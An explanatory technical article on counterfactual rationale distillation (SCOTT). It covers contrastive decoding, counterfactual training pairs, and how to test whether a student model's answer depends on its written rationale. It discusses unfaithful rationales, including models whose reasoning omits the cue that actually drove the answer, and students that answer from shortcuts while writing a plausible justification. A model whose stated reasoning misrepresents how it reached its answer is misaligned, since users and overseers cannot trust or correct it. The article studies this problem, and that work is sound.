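# Training student models to answer from the rationales they write: counterfactual rationale distillation and how its success is measured

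## Why might a student model ignore the rationale it has just written?

Rationale distillation trains a small language model on step-by-step reasoning that a larger one has written. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far, and a decoding rule picks one. In 2022 researchers reported that large models answer many questions better when they write out intermediate steps before the answer, a practice called chain-of-thought prompting. A rationale is the free text a model writes to justify an answer, and a chain of thought is a rationale that comes before the answer.

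Large models are expensive to run. *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2023) puts the memory needed to serve a single 175-billion-parameter model at 350 gigabytes or more. Distillation transfers some of a large model's ability to a smaller, cheaper one. The large model, or teacher, writes rationales for a set of questions with known answers. Developers then fine-tune the small model, or student, by continuing its training on this narrower set of texts until it outputs its own rationale and answer.

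A student's answer may not depend on the rationale it has just written. *SCOTT* (Self-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Distillation; Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) includes the question "Would someone with back pain enjoy picking strawberries?" The gold (correct) answer is no. A student may write that picking strawberries means hours of stooping, that stooping hurts a bad back, and that the answer is therefore no. But the words "back pain" and "enjoy" might have been enough to produce "no", in which case the rationale had no effect on the answer.

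### The training recipe and its loss

The procedure that practitioners now follow has two stages, which Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, set out formally. The teacher receives each training question *q* and generates a rationale *r* and an answer *a*. Developers discard every example whose answer differs from the gold answer, then adjust the student's parameters to minimise

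$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(q,r,a)} \log P_S(r, a \mid q),$$

where $P_S$ is the probability that the student assigns. The loss is low when the student gives high probability to exactly the tokens that the teacher wrote. Developers use the teacher's text rather than its token probabilities because companies often keep the probabilities of proprietary models to themselves, and because different model families cut text into different tokens.

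The chain rule of probability splits the loss for one example into two parts, as *HEAL* (2026) writes it out:

$$-\log P_S(r, a \mid q) = -\sum_{t} \log P_S(r_t \mid q, r_{<t}) \; - \; \sum_{k} \log P_S(a_k \mid q, r, a_{<k}).$$

The rationale term trains the student to write a rationale, such as "picking strawberries means stooping", token by token. The answer term trains it to write the answer, "no", given both the question and the rationale.

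Interest in this simple kind of training revived after the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned several small open models on the reasoning text of its R1 model, according to *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026). However, most of the students that Kajitsuka and colleagues distilled scored lower on five mathematics benchmarks after distillation than before. On 15 other tasks, which they had selected because the teachers were far ahead of the students, distillation mostly helped.

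Wang and colleagues used an older variant, in which the teacher sees the gold answer and only has to justify it. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, measured the effect of showing the answer. They had Qwen3-8B write rationales for the same 935 mathematics problems with and without the answer, kept only the correct rationales, and fine-tuned the model on each set. Training on the rationales written with the answer visible left the model 16.2 points worse on the MATH-500 benchmark, but there was no loss on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science. All four of Wang and colleagues' datasets have fixed answer options, so the result is mainly a warning against applying their method to mathematics.

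### Three places to put the rationale

Developers who have a teacher's rationales can train on them in three ways. In the rationale-first design, also called self-rationalization, the student's output for the strawberry question is the passage about stooping followed by "no". In the answer-first design it is "no" followed by the passage. The side-task design, which Hsieh and colleagues introduced as "Distilling step-by-step", has the student learn two jobs: a prefix on the question marks whether it should output the answer or the rationale, and the loss is

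$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}},$$

with λ setting the weight of the rationale job. In use, one requests the answer alone.

Only the rationale-first design lets the rationale affect the answer. An answer-first student outputs "no" before it writes about the stooping, and a language model does not revise what it has already written. A side-task student produces the answer and the rationale in separate runs, each without access to the other. Training on rationales can still improve the answers in both of these designs, because it changes the parameters that produce them. But in either one, the rationale a user reads did not influence the answer that comes with it, so Wang and colleagues chose rationale-first.

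Training on rationales can change a student's parameters in ways that greatly improve its accuracy, even when it answers before writing a rationale. In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) fine-tuned three small models on three commonsense datasets, placing the rationale either before or after the answer. Answer-first students scored higher in all nine pairings of model and dataset. For GPT-2 on CommonsenseQA, a five-choice test, accuracy was 63.1% without rationales, 67.2% with the rationale first and 70.9% with the answer first. Wadhwa and colleagues then shuffled the words of every training rationale into nonsense. The answer-first student still reached 69.6%, while the rationale-first student fell to 34.6%. So a gain in accuracy after rationale distillation is no evidence that the student reasons its way to answers. The rationale-first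 student's drop is consistent with its answers depending on the rationale, but learning to generate scrambled text may also have reduced its accuracy.

### Why putting the rationale first is not enough

The answer term of the loss conditions on both the question and the rationale, but it does not fix how much weight each receives. Because each question in an ordinary training set has a single gold answer, a student that maps questions straight to answers can in principle drive this term to zero, as can a student that reads the rationale. Which of the two the student does depends on which mapping is easier to learn.

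Researchers have drawn opposite predictions from this formula. *Distilling Reasoning Ability from Large Language Models with Adaptive Thinking* (2024) argues that a teacher's rationale usually contains the answer, so a student that writes the rationale first will rely on it far more than on the question, and small errors in the rationale will make its answers wrong. Wang and colleagues worried that the student would instead rely on the question and neglect the rationale. Both outcomes are compatible with the loss, so which one occurs depends on the training data, where Wang and colleagues identified two failures.

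One reason lies with the teacher, whose rationales may be vacuous. In the strawberry example, when the teacher chose the most probable token at each step, it wrote that the back is a part of the body, that "the back is not a fruit", and that someone with back pain would thus not enjoy picking strawberries. The conclusion is right, but nothing before it supports it. To see how common this is, Wang and colleagues examined 100 random rationales that GPT-3, a large model from 2020, had written for StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions whose reasoning steps are left implicit. They found that 42% added no information beyond the question and 37% did not justify the answer. With a sample of 100, the first figure could be off by about ten points either way, but a student that learns from such data would still often see a rationale and an answer with no logical connection between them.

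The other failure occurs in the student, which may learn a shortcut, a statistical link between question and answer that makes the rationale unnecessary. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes models for diagnosing pneumonia that relied on hospital identifiers instead of medical signs. In question answering, picking the first proper name in a document is a surprisingly good way to answer "who?" questions, according to the SCOTT team's account on Amazon Science. Similarly, a student that has met many questions pairing an ailment with a physical chore may use that pattern to answer "no" to the strawberry question.

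The two failures plausibly reinforce each other, since a student gains little from attending to rationales that carry little information about the answer. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* (Xie, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives this diagnosis for later students with about seven billion parameters. It argues that noisy rationales lead the student to rely on correlations between question and answer, and that the student then produces sound rationales with wrong answers, or flawed rationales with correct answers.

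### Accuracy, consistency, dependence and faithfulness

A student is accurate on the strawberry question if it answers "no". It shows rationale-answer consistency if its rationale supports whatever answer it gives, right or wrong, and whatever caused that answer. Its answer depends on the rationale if changing the rationale, with the question held fixed, changes the answer accordingly. One can test this by teacher forcing, which means feeding the student's decoder a text of one's own choosing in place of the text the student generated. Four imaginary students show how these properties come apart:

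| Student's own rationale | Its answer | Its answer when fed a rationale for the opposite answer | Accuracy | Consistency | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking means stooping, which hurts a bad back | "no" | "yes" | holds | holds | holds |
| Picking means stooping, which hurts a bad back | "no" | "no" | holds | holds | fails |
| The back is not a fruit | "no" | "no" | holds | fails | fails |
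| Picking is gentle exercise, which eases a bad back | "yes" | "no" | fails | holds | holds |

The outputs alone don't distinguish the students in the top two rows. A student can also depend on its rationale only weakly, copying the last sentence ("thus, someone with back pain would not...") while the reasons before it don't affect its answer.

Faithfulness, the most demanding of the four, requires the rationale to accurately represent how the model reached its answer. It has no column in the table because none of those observations would establish it. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) added cues to prompts, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain option, and selected the cases where the model switched to that option. In two small students distilled from DeepSeek-R1, confidence in the suggested answer often rose during a rationale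 that never mentioned the cue. The rationale influenced the answer but omitted a reason for it. The term is used more loosely in the literature. Xie and colleagues, for instance, use "faithfulness" for whether a rationale supports the student's own answer, which is what we call consistency above.

How much current models depend on their rationales varies with the model and the test. Yamaguchi (2026), in *Mitigating Query Shortcuts in Chain-of-Thought with Context-Aware Decoding*, gave Qwen3-8B grade-school mathematics problems. It solved 50% with no rationale, 89% with its own, and 43% with a rationale taken from another problem. Its own rationales helped, but with an irrelevant one it kept most of the accuracy it had from the question alone, so it can still answer directly from the question. Ignoring an irrelevant text is sensible, though, and the 43% does not show how often the model bypasses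 a good rationale. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), blanking out the rationale changed the answer in at most 20% of cases for 18 of 20 pairings of model and dataset, although replacing it with a wrong rationale changed answers more often.

Students distilled from recent reasoning models may rely on their rationales more than students from 2023 did. Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared each model's answers before and after reasoning, on tests that included StrategyQA and CommonsenseQA. The answer changed in 65% of cases for students distilled from R1, compared with 25% for ordinary instruction-tuned models. They did not alter the rationales, so this is only indirect evidence that the answers depend on them, but it is a reason not to assume that every distilled student ignores what it writes.

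The difference affects users when the rationale is wrong. Suppose the strawberries grow on waist-high tables, so nobody has to stoop. A user who reads the student's rationale can spot the mistaken premise, correct it, and expect the answer to change. If the answer came from a shortcut, it stays "no" because the rationale played no part in it. Wang and colleagues present this kind of control as an important use of faithful rationales, and their method changes both the teacher and the student's training to achieve it. Contrastive decoding makes the teacher favour words that are more likely given the right answer. The student also trains on counterfactual pairs, each made of a wrong answer and a rationale written to support it, so it sees the same question with more than one answer.

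## How does contrastive decoding make a teacher's rationale support the answer?

Contrastive decoding leaves the teacher's parameters as they are and changes only the rule for choosing each token of a rationale.

Wang and colleagues give the teacher a few worked examples, each with a question, its gold answer and a rationale that a person wrote to justify it. The prompt ends with a new question and its gold answer, such as "The answer is no", and the teacher continues with a rationale. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, takes the most probable token at every step:

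$$t_i = \arg\max_{t} P(t \mid q, a^*, t_{<i}),$$

where *q* is the question, $a^*$ is the gold answer and $t_{<i}$ is the rationale so far. The gold answer is in the prompt, but nothing in this rule makes it matter. After a question about back pain, a sentence about the back being a part of the body is a likely continuation whether the prompt says "yes" or "no". Greedy decoding takes account of how likely a token is and ignores whether the answer had anything to do with it.

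### Running the teacher with two answers

One can find out how much the answer contributes by changing it. The technique began as a comparison between two models: Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, set a large model against a small one from the same family, to avoid the repetitive text that both tend to produce. Wang and colleagues use a single model and vary the prompt instead. At each step they run the teacher twice, with the same question and the same partial rationale, but with the gold answer $a^*$ in one prompt and a different answer $a'$ in the other. They call the difference the plausibility growth of a token:

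$$G(t) = \log P(t \mid a^*) - \log P(t \mid a').$$

(The question and the partial rationale are in both conditions, and the formula leaves them out for brevity.) A token with zero growth is equally likely under either answer. Growth can't be the only criterion, because a rationale also needs words like "the", which have almost none. Wang and colleagues therefore add it to the greedy score. With log probabilities throughout, the final score is

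$$S(t) = \log P(t \mid a^*) + G(t) = 2\log P(t \mid a^*) - \log P(t \mid a').$$

Choosing the highest *S* is the same as choosing the highest value of $P^2/P'$, where *P* is the token's probability given the gold answer and $P'$ its probability given the other one. Here is an example with invented numbers for the strawberry question, where the gold answer is "no":

| Token | *P*, given "no" | *P′*, given "yes" | *P*²/*P′* |
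|---|---|---|---|
| "body" | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| "stooping" | 0.25 | 0.05 | 1.25 |

Greedy decoding picks "body". The contrastive score picks "stooping", which is less likely overall but five times as likely when the answer is "no".

Wang and colleagues tried both an empty string and a wrong answer as $a'$. With an empty string, the second prompt contains no answer, so the contrast penalises words the teacher would have written without seeing one. With a wrong answer, the second prompt asserts "yes" on the strawberry question. For multiple-choice questions, they picked one of the wrong options at random. Using a wrong answer favours words that fit "no" better than "yes". The empty string can also favour a word like "because", which may become more likely whenever the prompt contains a definite answer. A wrong answer gives such a word no advantage, because both prompts make it about equally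 likely.

On the actual strawberry question, with an empty string as the contrast, the teacher wrote that manual labour can cause back pain. With the wrong answer as the contrast, it wrote that the spine supports the body and that a person with back pain would not be able to pick strawberries. Both rationales are more relevant than its remark under greedy decoding that the back is not a fruit, but neither is a strong argument. The first doesn't address how labour feels to someone who already has back pain, and the second comes close to just asserting the answer.

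Bayes' rule helps to explain what the growth term measures. The growth of all the tokens in a rationale *r* adds up to the logarithm of $P(r \mid q, a^*)/P(r \mid q, a')$. If the teacher's probabilities were fully coherent, that sum would equal

$$\log \frac{P(a^* \mid q, r)}{P(a' \mid q, r)} - \log \frac{P(a^* \mid q)}{P(a' \mid q)},$$

which is how far the rationale shifts the odds from the wrong answer towards the gold one. This is a reasonable definition of support. It also has an obvious loophole, since few things shift the odds as much as a plain statement of the answer.

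The method only works if the developer can see the teacher's probabilities, because it has to score every candidate token under both prompts. A company's interface that returns only text would not provide them. Wang and colleagues used GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters that they could run on their own machines. Scoring under the second prompt also adds one more pass through the teacher for every token. Neither requirement is prohibitive, and developers can now choose from much stronger open models.

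### Rare tokens and the missing cutoff

Dividing by a very small probability can give an unlikely token the highest score, and differences between such small probabilities are often noise. Suppose a third token has probability 0.001 given "no" and 0.0000001 given "yes". Its score is 10, eight times that of "stooping", although the teacher, given "no", would normally write it only once in a thousand times.

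Li and colleagues had encountered this problem. In their main example, a sentence about Barack Obama's birth, the token "NetMessage" had the highest contrast of any token, 10.6 on a natural-log scale, although its probability was about three in a billion under the large model and even less under the small one. They therefore added a plausibility cutoff, which discards every token whose probability under the large model is below a tenth of the top token's. In the strawberry example, the threshold would be 0.04, so the cutoff keeps "stooping" and discards the rare token. The cutoff also protects obvious continuations. After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability near 0.99, so its contrast is close to zero, and without the cutoff almost any odd token could have a higher contrast.

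When Li and colleagues removed the cutoff, the text's score on MAUVE, a measure of similarity to human writing with a maximum of 1, dropped from 0.92 to 0.01.

Wang and colleagues describe no cutoff. How much this matters depends on whether their formula adds the probability *P* to the growth, as printed, or log *P*, as in the score *S* above. Both versions rank "stooping" above "body", but they treat rare tokens very differently. With log *P*, a token with the probabilities of "NetMessage" would score about 0.0001 on the $P^2/P'$ scale and rank well below the leading tokens. With plain *P*, which can never add more than 1, the same token would still score about 10.6 and outrank every other token.

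Human raters judged 97% of the contrastive rationales grammatical, so the method cannot often have chosen rare tokens because of inflated scores. Using the logarithmic version would explain this. Another likely reason is that both probabilities come from the same model, with prompts that differ by a word, so the two probabilities for a nonsensical token should rarely differ by a factor of thousands. It is still worth using the logarithm and adding a cutoff when implementing the method from the paper, since this takes very little extra work.

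### Do the rationales support the answers better?

Wang and colleagues tested the teacher's rationales with a simulator, in this case a fine-tuned T5-large, a language model much smaller than the teacher. They measured how many points more accurately it named the gold answer when it saw the rationale as well as the question. An earlier version of the paper by Wang and colleagues prints the scores:

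| Dataset | Human-written | Greedy | Contrast with empty string | Contrast with wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (five options) | 16.5 | 12.4 | 18.7 | 21.1 |
| StrategyQA (yes/no) | 15.2 | 26.0 | 29.9 | 33.0 |
| CREAK (true/false claims about people, places and things) | 15.7 | 18.3 | 19.4 | 21.9 |
| QASC (eight options, combining science facts) | 45.6 | 39.8 | 50.8 | 52.1 |

The wrong-answer contrast scores highest on all four datasets, followed by the empty-string contrast. The wrong answer's gain over greedy decoding ranges from 3.6 points on CREAK to 12.3 on QASC. On QASC, most of the gain comes from having any contrast, since the empty string adds 11.0 points. On CREAK, the empty string adds only 1.1 points, and using a wrong answer instead adds another 2.5.

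The scores for human-written rationales are harder to explain. Wang and colleagues write that greedy decoding produces less consistent rationales than human annotators do, and they take this to confirm that language models tend to write text unconnected to the answer. Their scores show that ordering on CommonsenseQA and QASC, but on StrategyQA and CREAK the greedy rationales score higher than the human ones, by more than ten points on StrategyQA. It seems unlikely that people justify answers so much worse than a model whose justifications are often vacuous. Perhaps the human rationales state the conclusion less often, which makes the answer harder for the simulator to predict. If so, the score partly measures how explicitly a rationale states the answer.

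The human ratings don't depend on a simulator. Three annotators judged 100 StrategyQA rationales from the different decoding methods:

| Decoding | Grammatical | Adds new information | Supports the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Contrast with empty string | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Contrast with wrong answer | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.63 |

The methods rank in the same order as with the simulator, which is encouraging, but the annotators did not agree very well. Fleiss' kappa was 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If each method contributed 100 rationales, the 15-point improvement in support from greedy to wrong-answer decoding is about two standard errors, and the 5-point difference between wrong-answer and empty-string decoding could easily be chance. The evidence for preferring a wrong answer to an empty string therefore comes mostly from the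 simulator.

Even with the best method, 37% of the rationales did not justify the answer. Wang and colleagues found the same figure for GPT-3's rationales before they applied any remedy. The samples were separate, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a better teacher might improve support for the answer as much as a better decoding rule. The decoding rule also includes a term for the token's own probability, which limits the contrast, and many rationales still failed in the ratings. Amazon Science's *Teaching language models to reason consistently* therefore overstates the effect when it says contrastive decoding ensures that rationales for true and false statements differ as much as possible.

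Contrastive decoding improves the rationale in some of the paper's examples. Asked to explain why Sam Harris does not worship Shiva, the teacher using greedy decoding wrote that Harris is a Hindu and that Shiva is a Hindu god, which supports the opposite answer. Both contrastive versions said that he is an atheist. Another example shows the method's limits. The question is whether a dozen pickles are good for easing hypertension, and the gold answer is no. The greedy rationale was about calories, while the wrong-answer contrast produced one about sodium, which is the right subject. But that rationale gave the recommended daily intake as 2,400 milligrams and the content of a dozen pickles as half a gram, about a fifth of that, which makes the pickles look fairly harmless. It used words associated with "no" without giving an argument for it, yet the annotators still rated it above the greedy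 one.

### Words that give the answer away

The growth term rewards a word for being more likely under the gold answer, whatever the reason. It rewards "stooping", a reason not to pick strawberries, but also "no", which is the answer itself. Suppose the strawberry rationale could open with "No", with probability 0.05 when the answer in the prompt is "no" and 0.001 when it is "yes". "No" would then score 2.5, more than "stooping". Li and colleagues' cutoff would not exclude it, because 0.05 is above the threshold of 0.04.

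The danger is greater when the contrast is a wrong answer than when it is an empty string. If the second prompt contained no answer, the teacher might open with "No" 2% of the time, and the score would fall to about 0.13. So the wrong-answer variant, which scored best on the simulator, also most strongly favours stating the answer, and such statements help a simulator as much as reasons do.

Wang and colleagues did not measure how often each method produces rationales that state the answer. In their examples, nearly all of the rationales end by restating it, including those from greedy decoding. When the question was whether workers at Nissan's headquarters eat with chopsticks, the greedy rationale opened with the answer, while the wrong-answer version began with the fact that the headquarters is in Japan. Wang and colleagues chose these examples because the annotators preferred the contrastive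 versions, so they can't show whether the methods differ in general. The rise in new information from 0.65 to 0.82 is better evidence that contrastive decoding does more than insert the answer, since inserting the answer would not bring in more facts. Contrastive decoding probably improves the content of the rationales, but nobody knows how much of the simulator's gain comes from content.

### Rationales written backwards from the answer

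A rationale may support its answer well and still be a poor example of how to find it. The teacher is given the answer before writing the rationale, but the student has to reach an answer without it. In a mathematics experiment, Lee and colleagues found a 16.2-point loss from rationales written with the answer visible, and they also investigated what causes it.

Lee and colleagues used Qwen3-8B as both teacher and student. The blind prompt contained only the problem, and the prompt they call leaked also included the gold answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. They sampled two rationales per problem under each prompt and kept a problem only if each prompt had produced a correct one. They repeated the main comparison with three random seeds.

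The original model solved 95.2% of MATH-500, a set of competition problems. It solved 95.1% after training on its own blind rationales and 78.9% after training on the leaked ones. The gap between these two scores hardly varied between seeds. It grew with difficulty, from 4.9 points on grade-school problems to 27.2 on problems from the AIME, a hard American competition, though that test had only 60 problems. The leaked rationales were usually shorter, but this did not cause the drop, because the model still solved 95.0% when Lee and colleagues trained it on blind rationales cut to matching lengths.

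Lee and colleagues traced most of the damage to rationales in which the answer appears early. The gold answer appeared within the first fifth of the text in 47.4% of the leaked rationales, against 26.6% of the blind ones. Training only on the early-answer part of the leaked set gave 64.2% accuracy, and training on the rest gave 86.2%. The problems themselves did not explain the gap, because training on blind rationales for the same two groups of problems gave 94.0% and 94.8%. Lee and colleagues then deleted the line where the answer first appeared from each early-answer rationale. Removing these lines, which made up only about 1.4% of the text, raised accuracy from 64.2% to 88.8%.

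The student trained on leaked rationales learned the same habit. On test problems, where no prompt contained the answer, it named its answer early 48.7% of the time, compared with 36.5% for the blind-trained student. It also wrote longer rationales and more often ran out of space before reaching an answer.

Seeing the answer mattered much less than the instruction that went with it. When Lee and colleagues left the gold answer in the prompt but told the model to derive the solution from scratch and state the answer only at the end, the student solved 90.7%. They describe this as recovering about two-thirds of the loss, though the printed figures are closer to three-quarters. Two more neutral instructions, again with the answer visible, reduced the loss to 1.3 and 0.7 points. The safest remedy is still to generate solutions without the answer and check them afterwards.

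Across eight models that each trained on their own rationales, the loss ranged from 1.2 to 29.8 points. Even leaked rationales improved a seven-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 from 79.6% to 82.4%, though blind ones raised it to 89.7%. In the setup closest to ordinary distillation, a Qwen3-1.7B student learned from the 8B model's rationales. Its loss averaged 6.9 points, but the three runs varied widely, at 16.8, 4.0 and −0.2. The loss for a small student learning from a larger teacher is therefore much less certain than one would assume from the headline figure.

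### From mathematics to commonsense questions

Wang and colleagues' prompt resembles the harmful condition more than the harmless ones. Every worked example puts the answer before its justification, which can lead the teacher to argue towards a known conclusion. Contrastive decoding then strengthens the answer's influence on each word. If the mathematics result carried over in full, the method would make the rationales more supportive of the answer but worse to learn from.

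The effect is probably smaller here. A solution to a competition problem in Lee and colleagues' data takes thousands of words of searching, checking and backtracking, and a model that sees the answer can skip the search. A StrategyQA rationale is two or three sentences long, and writing it mostly requires recalling a relevant fact. The symptom that did most of the damage also seems rarer, since the published examples usually state the answer at the end. Finally, Qwen3-8B already had a near-perfect score, but a T5 student has no long-form reasoning skill for bad rationales to destroy.

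The multiple-choice results seem to point the same way, although both students had trained on mathematics. On MMLU, which covers many school and university subjects, the blind-trained student scored 54.8% and the leaked-trained student 54.0%. On GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, the leaked-trained student was slightly ahead. These results show that bad mathematics rationales did not damage performance on multiple-choice questions, but not that training on commonsense rationales written backwards from the answer would do no harm, because Lee and colleagues did not train on any.

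The harm could also arise in commonsense questions. A teacher that is given "no" as the answer to the strawberry question will probably mention stooping and leave out that some farms grow strawberries on waist-high tables. The student then sees only facts that favour the right answer, and gets no practice in recalling facts on both sides and weighing them. On a new question, it has to settle on an answer, in effect, before it can choose which facts to recall. This is a guess about how the problem would look outside mathematics. Wang and colleagues' experiments can't test it, because all their students learned from rationales whose writer, human or machine, already had the answer, and there was no comparison group trained on rationales written without it.

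Such a comparison would be easy to run. A modern open teacher could write the first set of rationales by answering the StrategyQA training questions without seeing the answers, with a filter to keep only those that reach the correct answer. Contrastive decoding on the same questions could produce a second set, and a third could combine the contrastive score with the instruction to derive first. The filter is weaker than in mathematics because a yes/no guess is right half the time, so a correct answer is little evidence of sound reasoning. Until someone trains students on all three sets, the mathematics result is a reason to be careful with answer-conditioned rationales, but we can't use it to estimate how much they hurt performance on commonsense questions.

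## How do counterfactual pairs teach a student to follow its rationale?

Contrastive decoding improves the rationales a student learns from, but the student can still learn to answer directly from the question and ignore the rationale. Wang and colleagues use counterfactual pairs to prevent this.

### Building a pair

To build a pair, Wang and colleagues choose a wrong answer $a'$ just as they do for contrastive decoding: the opposite answer on yes/no and true/false questions, and a random wrong option on the rest. They then put $a'$ into the teacher's prompt as though it were correct, and the teacher writes a rationale $r'$ for it by contrastive decoding. For the strawberry question, the prompt would end with "The answer is yes", and the teacher might write that picking strawberries is gentle exercise, which eases a bad back. In *consistent CoT distillation*, the code that Wang and colleagues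 released, the gold answer now serves as the contrast. (The code also adds log probabilities rather than plain ones, which settles how to read the printed formula for the contrastive score.)

A developer needs a teacher model for this step because existing datasets of human rationales justify only correct answers. For the same reason, Wang and colleagues could not use counterfactual pairs to train the student that learned from human rationales.

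A random wrong answer can be hard to argue for. One CommonsenseQA question in the teacher's prompt asks which home entertainment equipment requires cable. The answer is a television, and the wrong options include a desk and a substation. A teacher that has to argue for "desk" may write a rationale that supports no answer. Many of the teacher's rationales failed to justify even the gold answer, and the share is probably higher for wrong answers. Wang and colleagues don't report the share for wrong answers, and they don't describe any filter that removes failed rationales.

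*COFFEQA* (2026), a more recent method that also distils from counterfactual text, does include such a check. It scores each counterfactual before training on it, because the teacher's text may not lead to the intended wrong answer, or may make it only slightly more predictable. A developer could add a similar check to Wang and colleagues' method by giving another model the question and *r′*, with any statement of the answer removed, and keeping the pair only if that model answers *a′*.

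### The loss and the tags

The students are T5 models, which have two parts: an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. For a counterfactual pair, the encoder receives the question, and the developer teacher-forces *r′* into the decoder. The loss covers only the tokens of the wrong answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{counterfactual}} = -\sum_{k} \log P_S(a'_k \mid q, r', a'_{<k}).$$

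On counterfactual examples, the loss covers only the answer, so the student learns only which answer to give after *r′*. If the loss also covered the tokens of *r′*, the student would learn to write arguments for wrong answers. On factual examples, the ordinary loss covers both the rationale and the answer. Wang and colleagues add the two losses together.

Each example also carries a tag, [Factual] or [Counterfactual], at the start of both the encoder's input and the decoder's text. Here are a complete factual example and a complete counterfactual one for the strawberry question, with invented rationales:

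| | Factual | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder input | [Factual] Would someone with back pain enjoy picking strawberries? | [Counterfactual] Would someone with back pain enjoy picking strawberries? |
| Decoder text | [Factual] Picking strawberries means hours of stooping, which hurts a bad back. So the answer is no. | [Counterfactual] Picking strawberries is gentle exercise, which eases a bad back. So the answer is yes. |
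| Where the loss applies | The whole decoder text | "yes" and the marker that ends the text |

In Wang and colleagues' example, the question is whether black-tailed jackrabbits fear the European wildcat. The wildcat preys on the jackrabbit in the counterfactual rationale but not in the factual one. The factual rationale also restates the verdict just before the answer, and the counterfactual one nearly does, ending with the point that the wildcat is a threat. A student could therefore get a low loss by using only the last sentence of the rationale and ignoring the reasons before it, which would be only the weak kind of dependence.

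The code weights the two losses differently from the printed formula. It averages each loss over its own tokens and gives each average a weight of 0.5. If the factual text is 40 tokens long and the counterfactual loss covers two, each counterfactual answer token counts 20 times as much as a token in the factual text, whereas the printed sum would count them equally. This weighting strongly pushes the student toward correct counterfactual answers, but it doesn't change which strategies can bring the loss to zero.

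The pairs increase the computation needed for training. The teacher writes two rationales per question instead of one, and contrastive decoding takes two passes per token, so preparing the data takes roughly four times as many teacher passes as writing a single greedy rationale for each question. Each step of training the student takes about twice as much computation, because the code processes a counterfactual batch alongside each factual one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the extra computation but give no timings. Once trained, the student takes no more computation to run than any other student that writes its rationale first.

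Anyone who reuses the code should check the wrong answers it produces. The instructions are to prepare a separate file of questions whose answers have already been changed, but the script then flips the yes/no answers in that file. The second flip restores the gold answers, so those examples are no longer counterfactual. Wang and colleagues may well have used an unflipped file.

### Why the pairs should break the shortcut

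The argument for the method is simplest if we leave out the tags. Suppose a student sees the strawberry question equally often with "no" and a rationale about stooping, and with "yes" and a rationale about gentle exercise. Call a student blind if its answer ignores the rationale. A blind student has to give "no" the same probability *p* in both cases, so its average loss on the answer is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln p - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-p).$$

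This loss is lowest at *p* = ½, where it equals ln 2, or about 0.693. Without reading the rationale, the student can't do better, however much it knows about backs and strawberries, because the question is the same both times. A student that reads the rationale can tell the two cases apart and bring its loss close to zero. Training adjusts the student's parameters to lower the loss, so it should push the student towards reading the rationale.

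With more options, a student that ignores the rationale does even worse. Its training target is the gold answer half the time, and the other half is spread over *k* − 1 wrong options, so its lowest average loss is ln 2 + ½ ln(*k* − 1). This is 1.39 for CommonsenseQA, which has five options, and 1.67 for QASC, which has eight.

This is a good argument, and Wang and colleagues describe the effect as removing the shortcut between the question and the gold answer. But they trained their students with tags, which weaken the argument considerably.

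### What a blind student can do with the tags

This argument comes from analyzing the loss, not from a published finding. A blind student ignores the rationale but still receives the tag. On a yes/no question, the tag and the gold answer together determine the training answer, so the student can answer "no" to the strawberry question under [Factual] and "yes" under [Counterfactual] without using the rationale. If it has learned the gold answers to the training questions, flipping them under [Counterfactual] brings its answer loss to zero in both modes. The same is true for the true/false claims in CREAK, so on two of the four datasets a student can bring the counterfactual loss to zero without ever using a rationale.

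This trick fails on questions with more options, because a gold answer such as "television" doesn't determine which wrong option the developer drew. Under [Counterfactual], a blind student can at best rule out the gold answer and spread its probability evenly over the other *k* − 1 options, for a loss of ln(*k* − 1). This is ln 4, or about 1.39, on CommonsenseQA and ln 7, or about 1.95, on QASC. (The code draws one wrong answer per question and reuses it each time, so a student could lower this loss somewhat by memorising the draws, but that would not help it on new questions.) Training therefore pushes the student strongly to read *r′*, but only in counterfactual mode. Under [Factual], a blind student can still reach zero answer loss, because each question has a single gold answer.

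So the loss permits the student to depend on its rationale, but it does not force it to do so in factual mode, which is the mode a user would choose. Three students with the same training loss on a yes/no question show what is at stake. Each is fed a rationale for "no" and a rationale for "yes" on the strawberry question, under each tag:

| Student | [Factual], rationale for "no" | [Factual], rationale for "yes" | [Counterfactual], rationale for "no" | [Counterfactual], rationale for "yes" |
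|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads in both modes | "no" | "yes" | "no" | "yes" |
| Reads only in counterfactual mode | "no" | "no" | "no" | "yes" |
| Never reads, but flips its answer with the tag | "no" | "no" | "yes" | "yes" |

The training set contains only the combinations in the first and last columns, where all three students agree. It has no examples of a wrong rationale under [Factual]. Users face that case when the student makes a mistake in its reasoning and they want to know whether its answer followed from that reasoning.

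Students may still learn to read the rationale rather than adopt one of the blind strategies. To flip its answer, a student must first work out the gold answer, which it often can't do early in training. The rationale usually comes close to stating the answer, and copying the answer from there lowers the loss under both tags. One rule is often easier to learn than two, so the student may well end up reading the rationale in both modes. This seems most likely when the answer is hard to predict from the question alone. It seems less likely on CommonsenseQA, where even GPT-2 answered most questions correctly without rationales in Wadhwa and colleagues' experiments. A student there probably gains less from reading its rationale under [Factual].

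### Why use the tags at all?

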